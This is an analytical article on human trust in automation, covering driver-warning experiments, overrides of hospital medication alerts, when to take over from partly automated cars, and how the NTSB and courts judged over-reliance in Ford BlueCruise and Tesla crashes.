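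Even systems that gave false alarms helped distracted drivers. Among drivers who were also doing a search task on a touchscreen, all three groups with a warning system lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner than those without one. Among undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system reacted later than those with no system. Lees and Lee suggest that these drivers may have been waiting for the alarm, which would mean they relied too much on the absence of a warning.

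These results come from small groups of 16, and the type of system made no significant difference in the final, sudden event. The alarms were also unrealistically frequent. Lees and Lee cite a road test with 66 drivers and 49,000 miles of driving, which had about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At the simulator's speed limit of 35 miles an hour, 17 alarms in 27 minutes is more than one per mile, or roughly 100 times the rate in the road test. Drivers who seldom hear an alarm have fewer chances to learn what triggers it, and over months they may find unnecessary alarms more annoying than the drivers in the simulator did.

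The order in which errors occur may matter as well as their type. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting simulated computer-security alerts with advice from an AI system. Those who received misleading advice early tended to keep checking and overruling the system even after it improved. Others received a run of correct advice and began to accept it almost automatically.

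This looks like a cry wolf effect that persists after the false alarms stop, but the evidence for the cause is weak. Malamas and Koutras also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, every participant met the same errors, though they may have noticed different ones. Some participants were not professional analysts, so the study can't show how analysts respond to their employer's real alerts.

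### Overridden medication alerts

Hospital software checks each drug order against the patient's record and may show an alert about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. The prescriber can change the order or override the alert. Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types studied there, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs to 2.2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of poor kidney function.

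Reviewers can judge an override appropriate without knowing whether the patient was later harmed. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, researchers studied 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Specialists from several fields first agreed on criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own experience. The criteria included whether the patient had taken the drug before, any recorded reactions, and whether the drug was only for comfort at the end of life. Setting criteria in advance limits hindsight bias, because a reviewer can't make up a stricter rule after learning that a patient was harmed.

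Many of the alerts had an obvious flaw. The software warned about combining two blood thinners when the doctor was switching a patient from one to the other. It also warned about paracetamol for patients whose recorded allergy was to a tablet combining paracetamol with another drug, such as oxycodone.

Two pharmacists applied the criteria independently and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They agreed on 92.1% of cases, but some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for that:

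κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each pharmacist had called a random 81.6% of overrides appropriate, they would have agreed on 0.816² + 0.184² ≈ 70% of cases. With the observed agreement of 92.1%, kappa would then be (0.921 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.74. The researchers reported 0.89, which is too high for these figures unless the pharmacists used more than two categories. Either value indicates good agreement, but two people applying the same criteria can agree and both be wrong.

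Reviewers who did not know which overrides were appropriate then looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by the drug. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

This supports the criteria, but it doesn't show that overriding the alerts caused the harm. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 events as only possibly due to the drug. Some of the association may also come from using the same measurement to judge both the override and the harm. Many alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that can lead to a dangerous rhythm when it is too long. The criteria for an appropriate override included the patient's QT interval beforehand, and an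 interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an adverse event. A patient whose interval was already long was therefore more likely to have both an inappropriate override and an adverse event, whatever the drug did. The only life-threatening event happened to a patient whose interval was 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later, but the reviewers couldn't be sure the drug was responsible.

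Most of the events followed appropriate overrides. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and the two event rates and the total of 56 events imply that about 43 events followed appropriate overrides and about 13 followed inappropriate ones. Appropriate overrides were less likely to be followed by an event, but there were far more of them. Someone who traced the injuries back to the overrides would therefore mostly find decisions that met the criteria.

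### Why the results for kidney alerts differ so much

Reviewers have reached very different verdicts on overrides of kidney alerts:

| Patients and type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients at the 793-bed hospital, drug substitution | Not given | 2.2% |
| Outpatients, kidney recommendations | Not given | 12% |
| Outpatients, drugs that can harm the kidneys | 78.2% | 29.4% |
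| Inpatients in Boston, 2017–2018, "avoid medication" | 100% | 76.5% |
| Inpatients in Boston, 2017–2018, "dose change" | 100% | 90.5% |

The 12% comes from *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, and the 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports the two results from Boston, where prescribers overrode all 42,195 kidney alerts in a year.

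The gap between 2.2% and 90.5% is probably mainly due to differences in the alerts. Brigham and Women's, which also appears to be the 793-bed hospital, replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015. Staff had tailored the old kidney alerts to individual patients. The new system did not calculate kidney function automatically, adjust the dose or suggest another drug, according to EHRIntelligence. In the intensive care units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active alerts. Reviewers thought only 12.5% of the new "dose change" alerts should have appeared.

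The reviewers may also have used different criteria for an appropriate override. In the outpatient study with the 29.4% result, most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily below a drug's limit. A reviewer who ignored whether a low reading was temporary would have approved fewer overrides. Researchers would need to have both sets of reviewers judge the same cases to find out how much the criteria affected the results.

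The Boston doctors overrode every alert, so they would have scored 90.5% on "dose change" alerts even if they had read none of them. Adding more worthless alerts would have raised their score. They wrongly overrode the other 9.5%, or about 3,500 alerts if the reviewed sample was typical. Reviewers found five adverse drug events in the cases they examined, and four of them followed inappropriate overrides.

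A low score can mislead in the opposite direction. In the intensive care units, prescribers overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, and reviewers judged 85.7% of the overrides they examined to be inappropriate. If the examined overrides were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 0.023 × 0.857 ≈ 2% of all such alerts, far less than the 9.5% for "dose change" alerts.

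Even this comparison covers only one kind of mistake, because a study of overrides leaves out doctors who comply with a bad alert, for example by dropping a suitable drug. The intensive care researchers suggest that prescribers accepted most alerts about older patients because these were the most specific to the patient. The researchers would have had to review the accepted alerts as well to find out how often accepting them was right.

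## When is it right to leave an automated car in control?

A doctor can accept or override a medication alert, but a driver whose car is steering itself has three choices. She can leave the system on and watch the road, leave it on and stop watching, or take over. Someone who knows only that the system was on can't tell whether the driver was watching, though she depends on the car far more when she isn't.

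### Trust doesn't settle whether to watch

A Level 2 driver must watch the road no matter how trustworthy her car is. At Level 3, she may watch a film until the car signals her to take over. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) adds that she must also notice serious failures of the vehicle itself.

A Level 2 driver also has a practical reason to keep watching: she doesn't know how often the car would fail alone. Suppose it has brought her home 300 times without trouble while she supervised. Some of those trips may have gone well because she nudged the wheel or braked, so they show only how well she and the car do together.

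Drivers behave differently in the two roles even when the car is the same. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) put 25 drivers in a simulator that drove identically for everyone. They told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their eyes on the road, as at Level 2, and the other that the simulator would handle everything but they must be ready to take over on request. The first group held their hands higher on the wheel around the time of a collision alert. Petkac and colleagues treat higher hands as a sign of lower trust, but this group had been told to hold the wheel, so their hand position is weak evidence of how much they trusted the car.

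People can trust a car's automation fairly well and still watch the road. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads. While using the automation, they rated their trust in it at about 75% on average. But they expected to monitor the road at least as much as in manual driving, and with cruise control on they kept a foot on or above the pedals 66% of the time. An experimenter in the back seat may have made them more careful than usual.

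Their steering also conflicted with the car's 3.1 times a minute. A conflict isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, because this car needs the driver's continuous help to stay in its lane.

### Roadworks and open motorway

Suppose a car's steering system fails once in every 200 passes through a certain kind of roadworks, and once in every 100,000 passes along stretches of open motorway of the same length. Each failure does 1,000 units of harm if the driver leaves the system on. Taking over always prevents that harm, but the effort and the small risk of a mistake count as 2 units of harm.

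| | Roadworks | Open motorway |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of failure per pass** | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Expected harm with the system on** | 5 | 0.01 |
| **Cost of taking over** | 2 | 2 |
| **Better choice** | Take over | Leave it on |

The two choices are equally good when the chance of failure is 2/1,000, or 1 in 500. This threshold comes from the same kind of comparison as the threshold for acting on an alert.

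If the driver takes over on all 200 passes through the roadworks, 199 takeovers will look like distrust in hindsight, because the system would have succeeded. But she loses only 400 units in total by taking over, compared with 1,000 if she had left the system on. Her trust may even have been perfectly calibrated, if she knew that the system succeeds 99.5% of the time. On the motorway, she is right to leave the system on, but it will fail on about one pass in 100,000, and people will then say that she overtrusted it.

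She could also leave the system on at the roadworks and watch it. If she catches a share *q* of the failures in time, her expected harm is 5 × (1 − *q*), plus any burden from watching. Even if watching is no burden, this option is better than taking over only if she catches more than 60% of the failures. She may not have time to catch that many between narrow barriers.

Her own experience will rarely be enough to show that the chance of failure is below 1 in 500. With the uniform prior used earlier, 300 flawless passes give an estimate of 1 in 302. The expected harm is still about 3.3 units, which is enough to justify taking over. She would need 499 flawless passes to bring the estimate below the threshold, so in practice she has to use records from many cars.

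The risk of taking over also depends on how she drives. On quiet motorways, the drivers Stapel and colleagues observed came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead about 81 times an hour when driving manually, but 11 times with the automation on. They reported feeling at risk in 3% of these close approaches. A driver who takes over out of caution may therefore add a danger she doesn't notice.

### Why a needless takeover looks like a prevented crash

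A driver who takes over at roadworks and gets through safely cannot tell from the outcome whether the car would have coped or hit a barrier. If she always takes over there, she may never learn whether she needed to. Air traffic controllers have the same difficulty when they turn an aircraft after a conflict alert.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the car will do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers wore virtual-reality headsets while their simulated car overtook other vehicles. The car failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning. Its programmed path led to a collision unless the driver intervened, so any intervention that avoided the motorcyclist prevented a crash.

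On a real road, investigators can instead use counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving company Waymo did this when trained operators switched off the automated driving:

1. Waymo gave its software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
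2. It checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaced that person's recorded path with a modelled reaction to the simulated car.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The third step prevents some false crashes. Schwall and colleagues imagine an automated car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. Its operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the automated car keeps slowing in a replay while the car behind stays at its recorded speed, the two may collide, although the driver behind would probably have braked.

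The results cover more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly from 2019 and nearly all with an operator at the wheel. There were 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 18 of them real and 29 simulated. In 27 of the simulated cases, the takeover had apparently prevented any contact. In the other two, contact still occurred after the takeover, but the replay suggested that it would have been worse otherwise. None of the 47 would have been likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated, so counting only real crashes would have missed most of them.

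In the replays, there was no contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers. The 29 cases with contact made up less than 0.1%, so the operators must have taken over more than 29,000 times. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers were for safety reasons, so these figures don't mean that the operators were nearly always too cautious.

Waymo produced these figures by simulating the software version that was in the car at the time, so they describe the system the operator had, not later versions. The figures also depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way up the lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour, because Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If that driver would have swerved, the operator's takeover did not prevent a crash.

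Waymo's model also gave each person a single reaction, although real reactions vary. Suppose 30% of drivers in the following car would have braked too late. A model with one typical reaction time would show no collision, so the takeover would look unnecessary even though it had removed a 30% chance of one. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo also has an interest in the results, and its reaction models are proprietary.

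Newer simulators that learn to generate video of traffic can have a different fault, leaving out collisions that should happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines generated videos in which the other road user instead swerves, changes speed or fades from view, the car leaves the path it was supposed to follow, or the scene freezes. An investigator who used such a simulator could wrongly conclude that a takeover was unnecessary.

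Even a perfect replay shows only whether the car would have failed on that occasion. The driver at the roadworks was right to take over on all 200 passes, even though replays would show the car failing on only one of them. To judge her decision, investigators need the failure rate, which they could estimate by replaying many passes through similar roadworks. They would also have to include passes on which drivers left the system on, because drivers are more likely to take over when the car seems to be in trouble.

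### Takeovers on ordinary roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before and after the system switched off. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with extra equipment, so these drivers may be unusually interested in automation. Most of the analysis uses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle, which excludes those made simply to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

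When drivers took over by braking or steering, they started doing so before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The gap was typically less than a tenth of a second, partly because braking often switches the system off.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. It may seem that the drivers made things worse, but time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it keeps falling until somebody brakes hard enough. A car 40 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres per second has 8 seconds left. A second later, at the same speeds, it has 7. To make the time rise, the driver must slow down, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

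(closing speed)² / gap = 5² / 40 ≈ 0.6 metres per second, every second

In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Only a replay with the system left on could show whether the time to collision would have fallen further if the driver had not taken over.

Wang and Zhou did nearly the reverse by simulating a human driver while the system was still on. They fitted a model to how people braked after 822 takeovers, then used it to predict how a person would have driven during the previous second. People were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than the modelled driver would have. This suggests that takeovers are partly a response to what the car is doing, rather than to a general distrust of automation. But the comparison only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, and a car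 that brakes later than a person would isn't necessarily about to crash.

They also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late, or didn't match it. If the system had not registered the vehicle, the driver had good reason to take over, but the recordings can't show which part of the system was at fault.

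### Trust after a failure

Ebinger and colleagues tested how drivers respond to risk and failure in a Level 3 simulator. The 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. They could watch YouTube videos while the car drove. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

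| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, from 1 to 7** | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| **Takeovers per drive** | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| **Share of viewing time spent on the video** | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Drivers' responses changed in a sensible direction, but without a failure rate nobody can say whether they changed by the right amount. The experiment also varied several things at once. The swerves were evidence that the car was less capable, which justified less trust. The threat to drivers' pay made a failure more costly, which justified more takeovers but was no reason to think the car less capable. Because the swerves stayed within the lane, anyone judging by outcome could call the extra takeovers needless.

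In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell by about a third after these failures, whether they came early or late in the drive. Among the 20 drivers who had the early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second one ended and later recovered fully. These drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, then returned to their earlier level.

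Ebinger and colleagues suggest helping drivers readjust their trust after a failure, because drivers lose the benefits of automation while they are reluctant to use it. But the full recovery of trust in their study may have been overtrust. The researchers had told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so drivers knew this version from only one 33-kilometre drive. It swerved into another lane twice during that drive, with no explanation or repair.

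Recovery of trust was easier to justify in two earlier simulator experiments, in which the car handled its own malfunction by signalling, slowing down and stopping at the roadside. In the first, with 31 participants, average trust among those who experienced the malfunction fell from 5.69 to 5.06 out of 7, then rose to 5.74 at the next rating. A first request to take over also lowered trust briefly, but after a second request near the end, trust stayed lower until the final rating.

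In the other experiment, researchers told some of the 47 participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors, and let these participants experience a safe stop during practice. Their trust hardly changed after a malfunction (5.75 to 5.67), while the other participants' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. A driver who already expects an occasional safe stop learns little from seeing one, so she has little reason to trust the car less.

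An early failure can have a longer effect. Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, had 61 people use a simulated automated car that zigzagged for 350 metres when the lane markings disappeared. This happened a minute into the drive for some and near the end for others. The first group's trust in the car rose once after the zigzag and then stopped rising, although the car went on to handle several situations well. The second group's trust kept rising until the zigzag.

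This doesn't necessarily contradict the result that timing made no difference. Ebinger and colleagues compared the immediate fall in trust, whereas Manchon and colleagues tracked trust throughout the drive. Ebinger's participants had also already completed two drives, though they believed those drives used other versions of the system. Most people whom Manchon and colleagues later interviewed did not understand why the car had zigzagged, and were surprised to learn that it needed lane markings. Had they known, they could have lowered their trust only for roads without markings.

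In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) tried to create overtrust and undertrust. They showed 42 students ten videos in which an automated car always succeeded or always failed, followed by 20 in which it failed once, four times or six times. Each student saw all three failure rates, on different days. The students' stated trust adjusted within about two videos after the run of successes and about four after the run of failures.

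After the first ten videos, these students' trust matched everything they had seen, so "overtrust" and "undertrust" are doubtful names for it. With a uniform prior, ten successes justify an estimated success rate of 11/12, or 92%, and ten failures justify 1/12, or 8%. The 92% estimate would even have been slightly too low for the car that went on to fail only once in 20 videos.

Before seeing how each video ended, the students also said whether they would take over. After the run of successes, their choices more often matched whether the car turned out to need a takeover. This may not reflect better judgment, since someone who never took over would have matched in 70% to 95% of the later videos. The students' stated trust followed the car's failure rate, but their takeover choices still reflected the first ten videos, so Ayoub and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary. The students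 were not at risk while watching the videos, so they might choose differently in a moving car.

### How drivers change with use

These experiments lasted from minutes to days, but people use their cars for years. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), 60 Australian drivers described how they had changed since getting cars with driver assistance. Some said their driving skills had declined, they tolerated more risk, or they paid less attention. One participant's wife borrowed a car without a reversing camera and found she couldn't park as well as she used to. The study did not measure any of these changes, and some participants had hardly used the systems in their cars.

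Using an automated car more doesn't always make drivers trust it more. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a road study of a prototype Level 3 car, published by Metz and colleagues in 2025. With repeated use, drivers understood the car better and felt safer in it, but their overall trust did not rise.

A loss of skill can change which choice is right even if trust stays the same. If the driver at the roadworks became so out of practice that the burden of taking over rose from 2 units to 6, it would be better to leave the system on, with its expected harm of 5. She would still be worse off than before, and the car would be no better.

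## How do investigators, courts and the public decide that a driver trusted too much?

If the driver at the roadworks leaves the system on and the car hits the barrier, strangers will decide whether she trusted it too much. Nobody measured her trust that morning, so they have to infer it from what the car recorded, what she tells them, and what the manufacturer had told her. To conclude that she crashed because she overtrusted the car, and that she should have known better, they need evidence on four points:

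| What they must establish | Where the evidence comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system was in control** | The car's logs, tests with an identical car | The logs may be missing, or the driver may have overridden part of the system |
| **The situation was beyond its capability** | Design documents, track tests, sensor records | A malfunction can look like a limit of the design |
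| **The driver depended on it** | Records of gaze, hands and pedals, earlier alerts | Drivers also look away for reasons unrelated to trust |
| **The driver could have known better** | The manual, warnings, advertising, her experience with the car | A general warning may leave out the limit that mattered |

A driver may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, if she knows that the car may not cope and looks away anyway, she has over-relied on it without overtrusting it.

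### The Ford crashes of 2024

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and recommends safety measures but doesn't punish anyone. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column checks whether the driver is looking ahead.

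In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a man was following directions to a charging station when his Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police that BlueCruise was on, and the car's records match his account.

The car probably could not have handled the stopped Honda. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not respond to any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford was concerned that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles and brake unnecessarily. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the automatic emergency brake to react to a stationary car at that speed at night. A Ford spokesperson, quoted by the television station KTVZ, stressed that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding is compatible with the crash, since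 a system can work as designed and still hit a stopped car.

The camera provides the best evidence that the driver depended on the system. It triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the navigation screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road added up to at most 0.4 seconds, although the NTSB elsewhere puts the total at about one second. The car's software rated him as attentive, and the car gave no alert during this period because a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its five-second timer.

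The driver could not have learned from the owner's manual that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The manual implied that the emergency brake could detect them at any speed the car could reach, so a careful reader might have expected the car to stop for the Honda. But the manual also told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and a driver who did so didn't need to know about the 65 mph limit.

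The NTSB also considered whether an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes just in time to avoid the Honda. She was only one driver, but her reaction is useful evidence because hindsight could not have influenced it.

The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver was distracted and over-relied on the automation. It defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. The finding is well supported by that definition, because the driver is responsible for watching the road at Level 2.

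The evidence that the driver overtrusted the car is weaker, because people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. To measure how much BlueCruise changed his behaviour, investigators would have to compare his glances with and without it, but the car recorded his gaze only while the system was on. The NTSB also cites evidence that he understood the system's limitations. This makes him more blameworthy, but it also makes overtrust less likely, because he may have known the risk and taken it.

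The second crash happened a week later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. A 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when her Ford hit a parked car whose driver had stopped to help another driver. Both of those drivers died. The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08.

According to the gaze records, she was looking ahead for the last five seconds. But a picture taken two seconds before the crash shows what looks like a phone in her left hand, between her eyes and the road, and the software could not distinguish looking at a phone there from looking at the road. Without the picture, an investigator might have concluded that she was watching the road and failed to react.

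The NTSB attributes the driver's distraction partly to over-reliance, because she had already received an alert for looking away and apparently held her phone in a way meant to avoid more alerts. But someone who has been drinking may use a phone at the wheel regardless of how much she trusts the car. The NTSB never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. It later states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, but nothing it reports about her supports that.

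How much time she had is also uncertain. At her speed, the road would have given her a clear view of the parked car for about five seconds, but a car ahead of her swerved around it at the last moment and may have blocked her view until then. The Ford stored only two seconds of the relevant sensor data, so the NTSB couldn't tell when that car changed lanes. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could have reacted is more convincing for someone obeying the speed limit, who would have had almost eight seconds.

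### Dividing the cause between driver and design

The NTSB ends an investigation with a statement of probable cause and any contributing factors. It attributed more of the driver's behaviour to design in its 2017 report on a crash near Williston, Florida, than in its report on the Ford crashes. In the Williston crash, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

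| Crash | What the NTSB said about the driver | What it said about the design | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Williston, 2016** | Inattention due to over-reliance | Autopilot's design contributed to the over-reliance by permitting long disengagement | The lorry driver failed to give way |
| **San Antonio, 2024** | Distraction stemming from over-reliance | The car could not detect and respond to the Honda | The Honda was stationary in a traffic lane |
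| **Philadelphia, 2024** | Alcohol, and distraction stemming from over-reliance and misuse; speeding contributed | Ford's speed controls permitted excessive speed | Cannabis may have worsened the impairment |

At Williston, the NTSB treated the design as one reason the driver stopped paying attention. For San Antonio, its statement of cause mentions only that the car failed to detect the Honda. But in the same report, the NTSB found that Ford's camera system did not effectively limit distraction because brief glances restarted the timer. It recommended that Ford change this. Someone who reads only the statement of cause will miss that finding and see the driver's inattention as more of a personal failing.

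One way to tell a personal failing from a design problem is to see how many other drivers make the same mistake. The NTSB describes a survey of Level 2 car owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Differences between the manufacturers' customers may explain part of this gap. But if half the owners of one make misunderstand their cars, an investigator should look at the design and advertising as well as the owner who crashed.

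### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, towards a junction where drivers must turn right. It went straight on through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The 44-year-old driver told police that he had passed out while using the car's driver assistance, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Local authorities initially reported that the system was engaged, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. On that evidence, the crash looked like a clear case of overtrust.

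Four days later, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing it after the crash. Tesla had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supports the main points. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's name for a Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, and the speed limit was 30 mph.

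*The Next Web* took this to mean that the NTSB had blamed the driver and cleared the software. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) was rightly more cautious, because the preliminary report does not determine a probable cause. The report's description of the override also leaves unclear whether the system was still steering.

The data show what happened to the pedal but not why, and the answer affects what anyone can say about the driver's trust:

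| Possible explanation | What it would mean for his trust |
|---|---|
| **He lost consciousness and his foot pushed the pedal down** | The override was not a decision, so it reveals nothing about his trust |
| **He found the car too slow and wanted to speed up** | He did not trust its choice of speed, though he may have overtrusted its steering to take the corner |
| **He mistook the accelerator for the brake** | He was trying to take over, and did it wrongly |

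Police found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid". These fit the explanation that he wanted to go faster, but they show only what he thought of the system at some point and don't establish what he was doing that evening. Medical evidence could help show whether he had really passed out. According to the police report, he was not drunk.

Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. According to the local news site Covering Katy, he was still in jail in mid-July, with bond set at $150,000 and his next court appearance scheduled for 10 August. The dead woman's family has sued him and Tesla.

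An earlier Texas crash also shows why investigators need to check whether a system was in control. After a Tesla crashed near Spring in April 2021, killing two people, early reports suggested that nobody had been driving. Autopilot needs both cruise control and automatic steering, but when the NTSB (2021) tested an identical car at the site, only the cruise control would work.

### What public records leave out

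In the Katy case, outsiders could correct their first impression because the NTSB published data from the car. For most crashes, they have only the reports that manufacturers must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for instance if someone died or an airbag went off. At 70 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. A report therefore doesn't show that the system was in control at impact.

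Manufacturers can also ask NHTSA to withhold information from the public versions as confidential. Tesla's entries typically omit the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without these details, outsiders can hardly tell whether the situation was beyond the system's capability or what the driver was doing.

TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes how the news site Electrek tried to fill such gaps by matching redacted entries with other information about the crashes. In two October 2025 cases, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped in the middle of a highway. The entries suggest that a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. They don't show whether the system or the driver stopped the car, or whether the driver had time to move it.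 Hill and Parkinson's (2026) *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* raises similar doubts about what the public can learn from these records.

Some crashes never reach the database, or reach it late. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. Because some manufacturers hear about more of their crashes than others, counting entries is a poor way to compare how often drivers of different makes over-rely on their cars.

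### How courts divide fault

A criminal court may convict a driver without deciding whether the car was defective. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 crash in Yokohama, Japan. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid the scene of an earlier collision. The Tesla then accelerated into the scene and killed a motorcyclist waiting there for help. The court found the Tesla's driver guilty of negligent driving. It did not rule on whether Autopilot was defective, because nobody could tell whether it had malfunctioned or reached a limit of its design.

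Civil courts can divide responsibility between several parties. To explore how, a committee of Japanese engineers and lawyers staged a mock trial in December 2022 about an invented crash. In the scenario, a driver has been using a Level 2 system on an expressway for about two hours, with the speed set at 120 km/h. He feels a little sleepy but carries on. His car is following a lorry at 80 km/h when the lorry suddenly changes lanes, revealing an object on the road. The car speeds up towards the object because the lorry is no longer in front. The driver brakes and swerves, and the car overturns. He is hurt, and an expensive vase he was carrying breaks. He sues the manufacturer and the dealer for $268,000.

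One expert in human factors testified that people find it hard to stay alert while monitoring, and miss more after about 30 minutes. The expert added that a driver who sees the system detect cars every day may come to expect it to detect everything. Another expert criticised the explanations the driver had received. The manufacturer had said that the system did not react to objects other than vehicles, but also that the emergency brake helped to avoid pedestrians. The dealer had given the driver a document to sign and explained nothing aloud.

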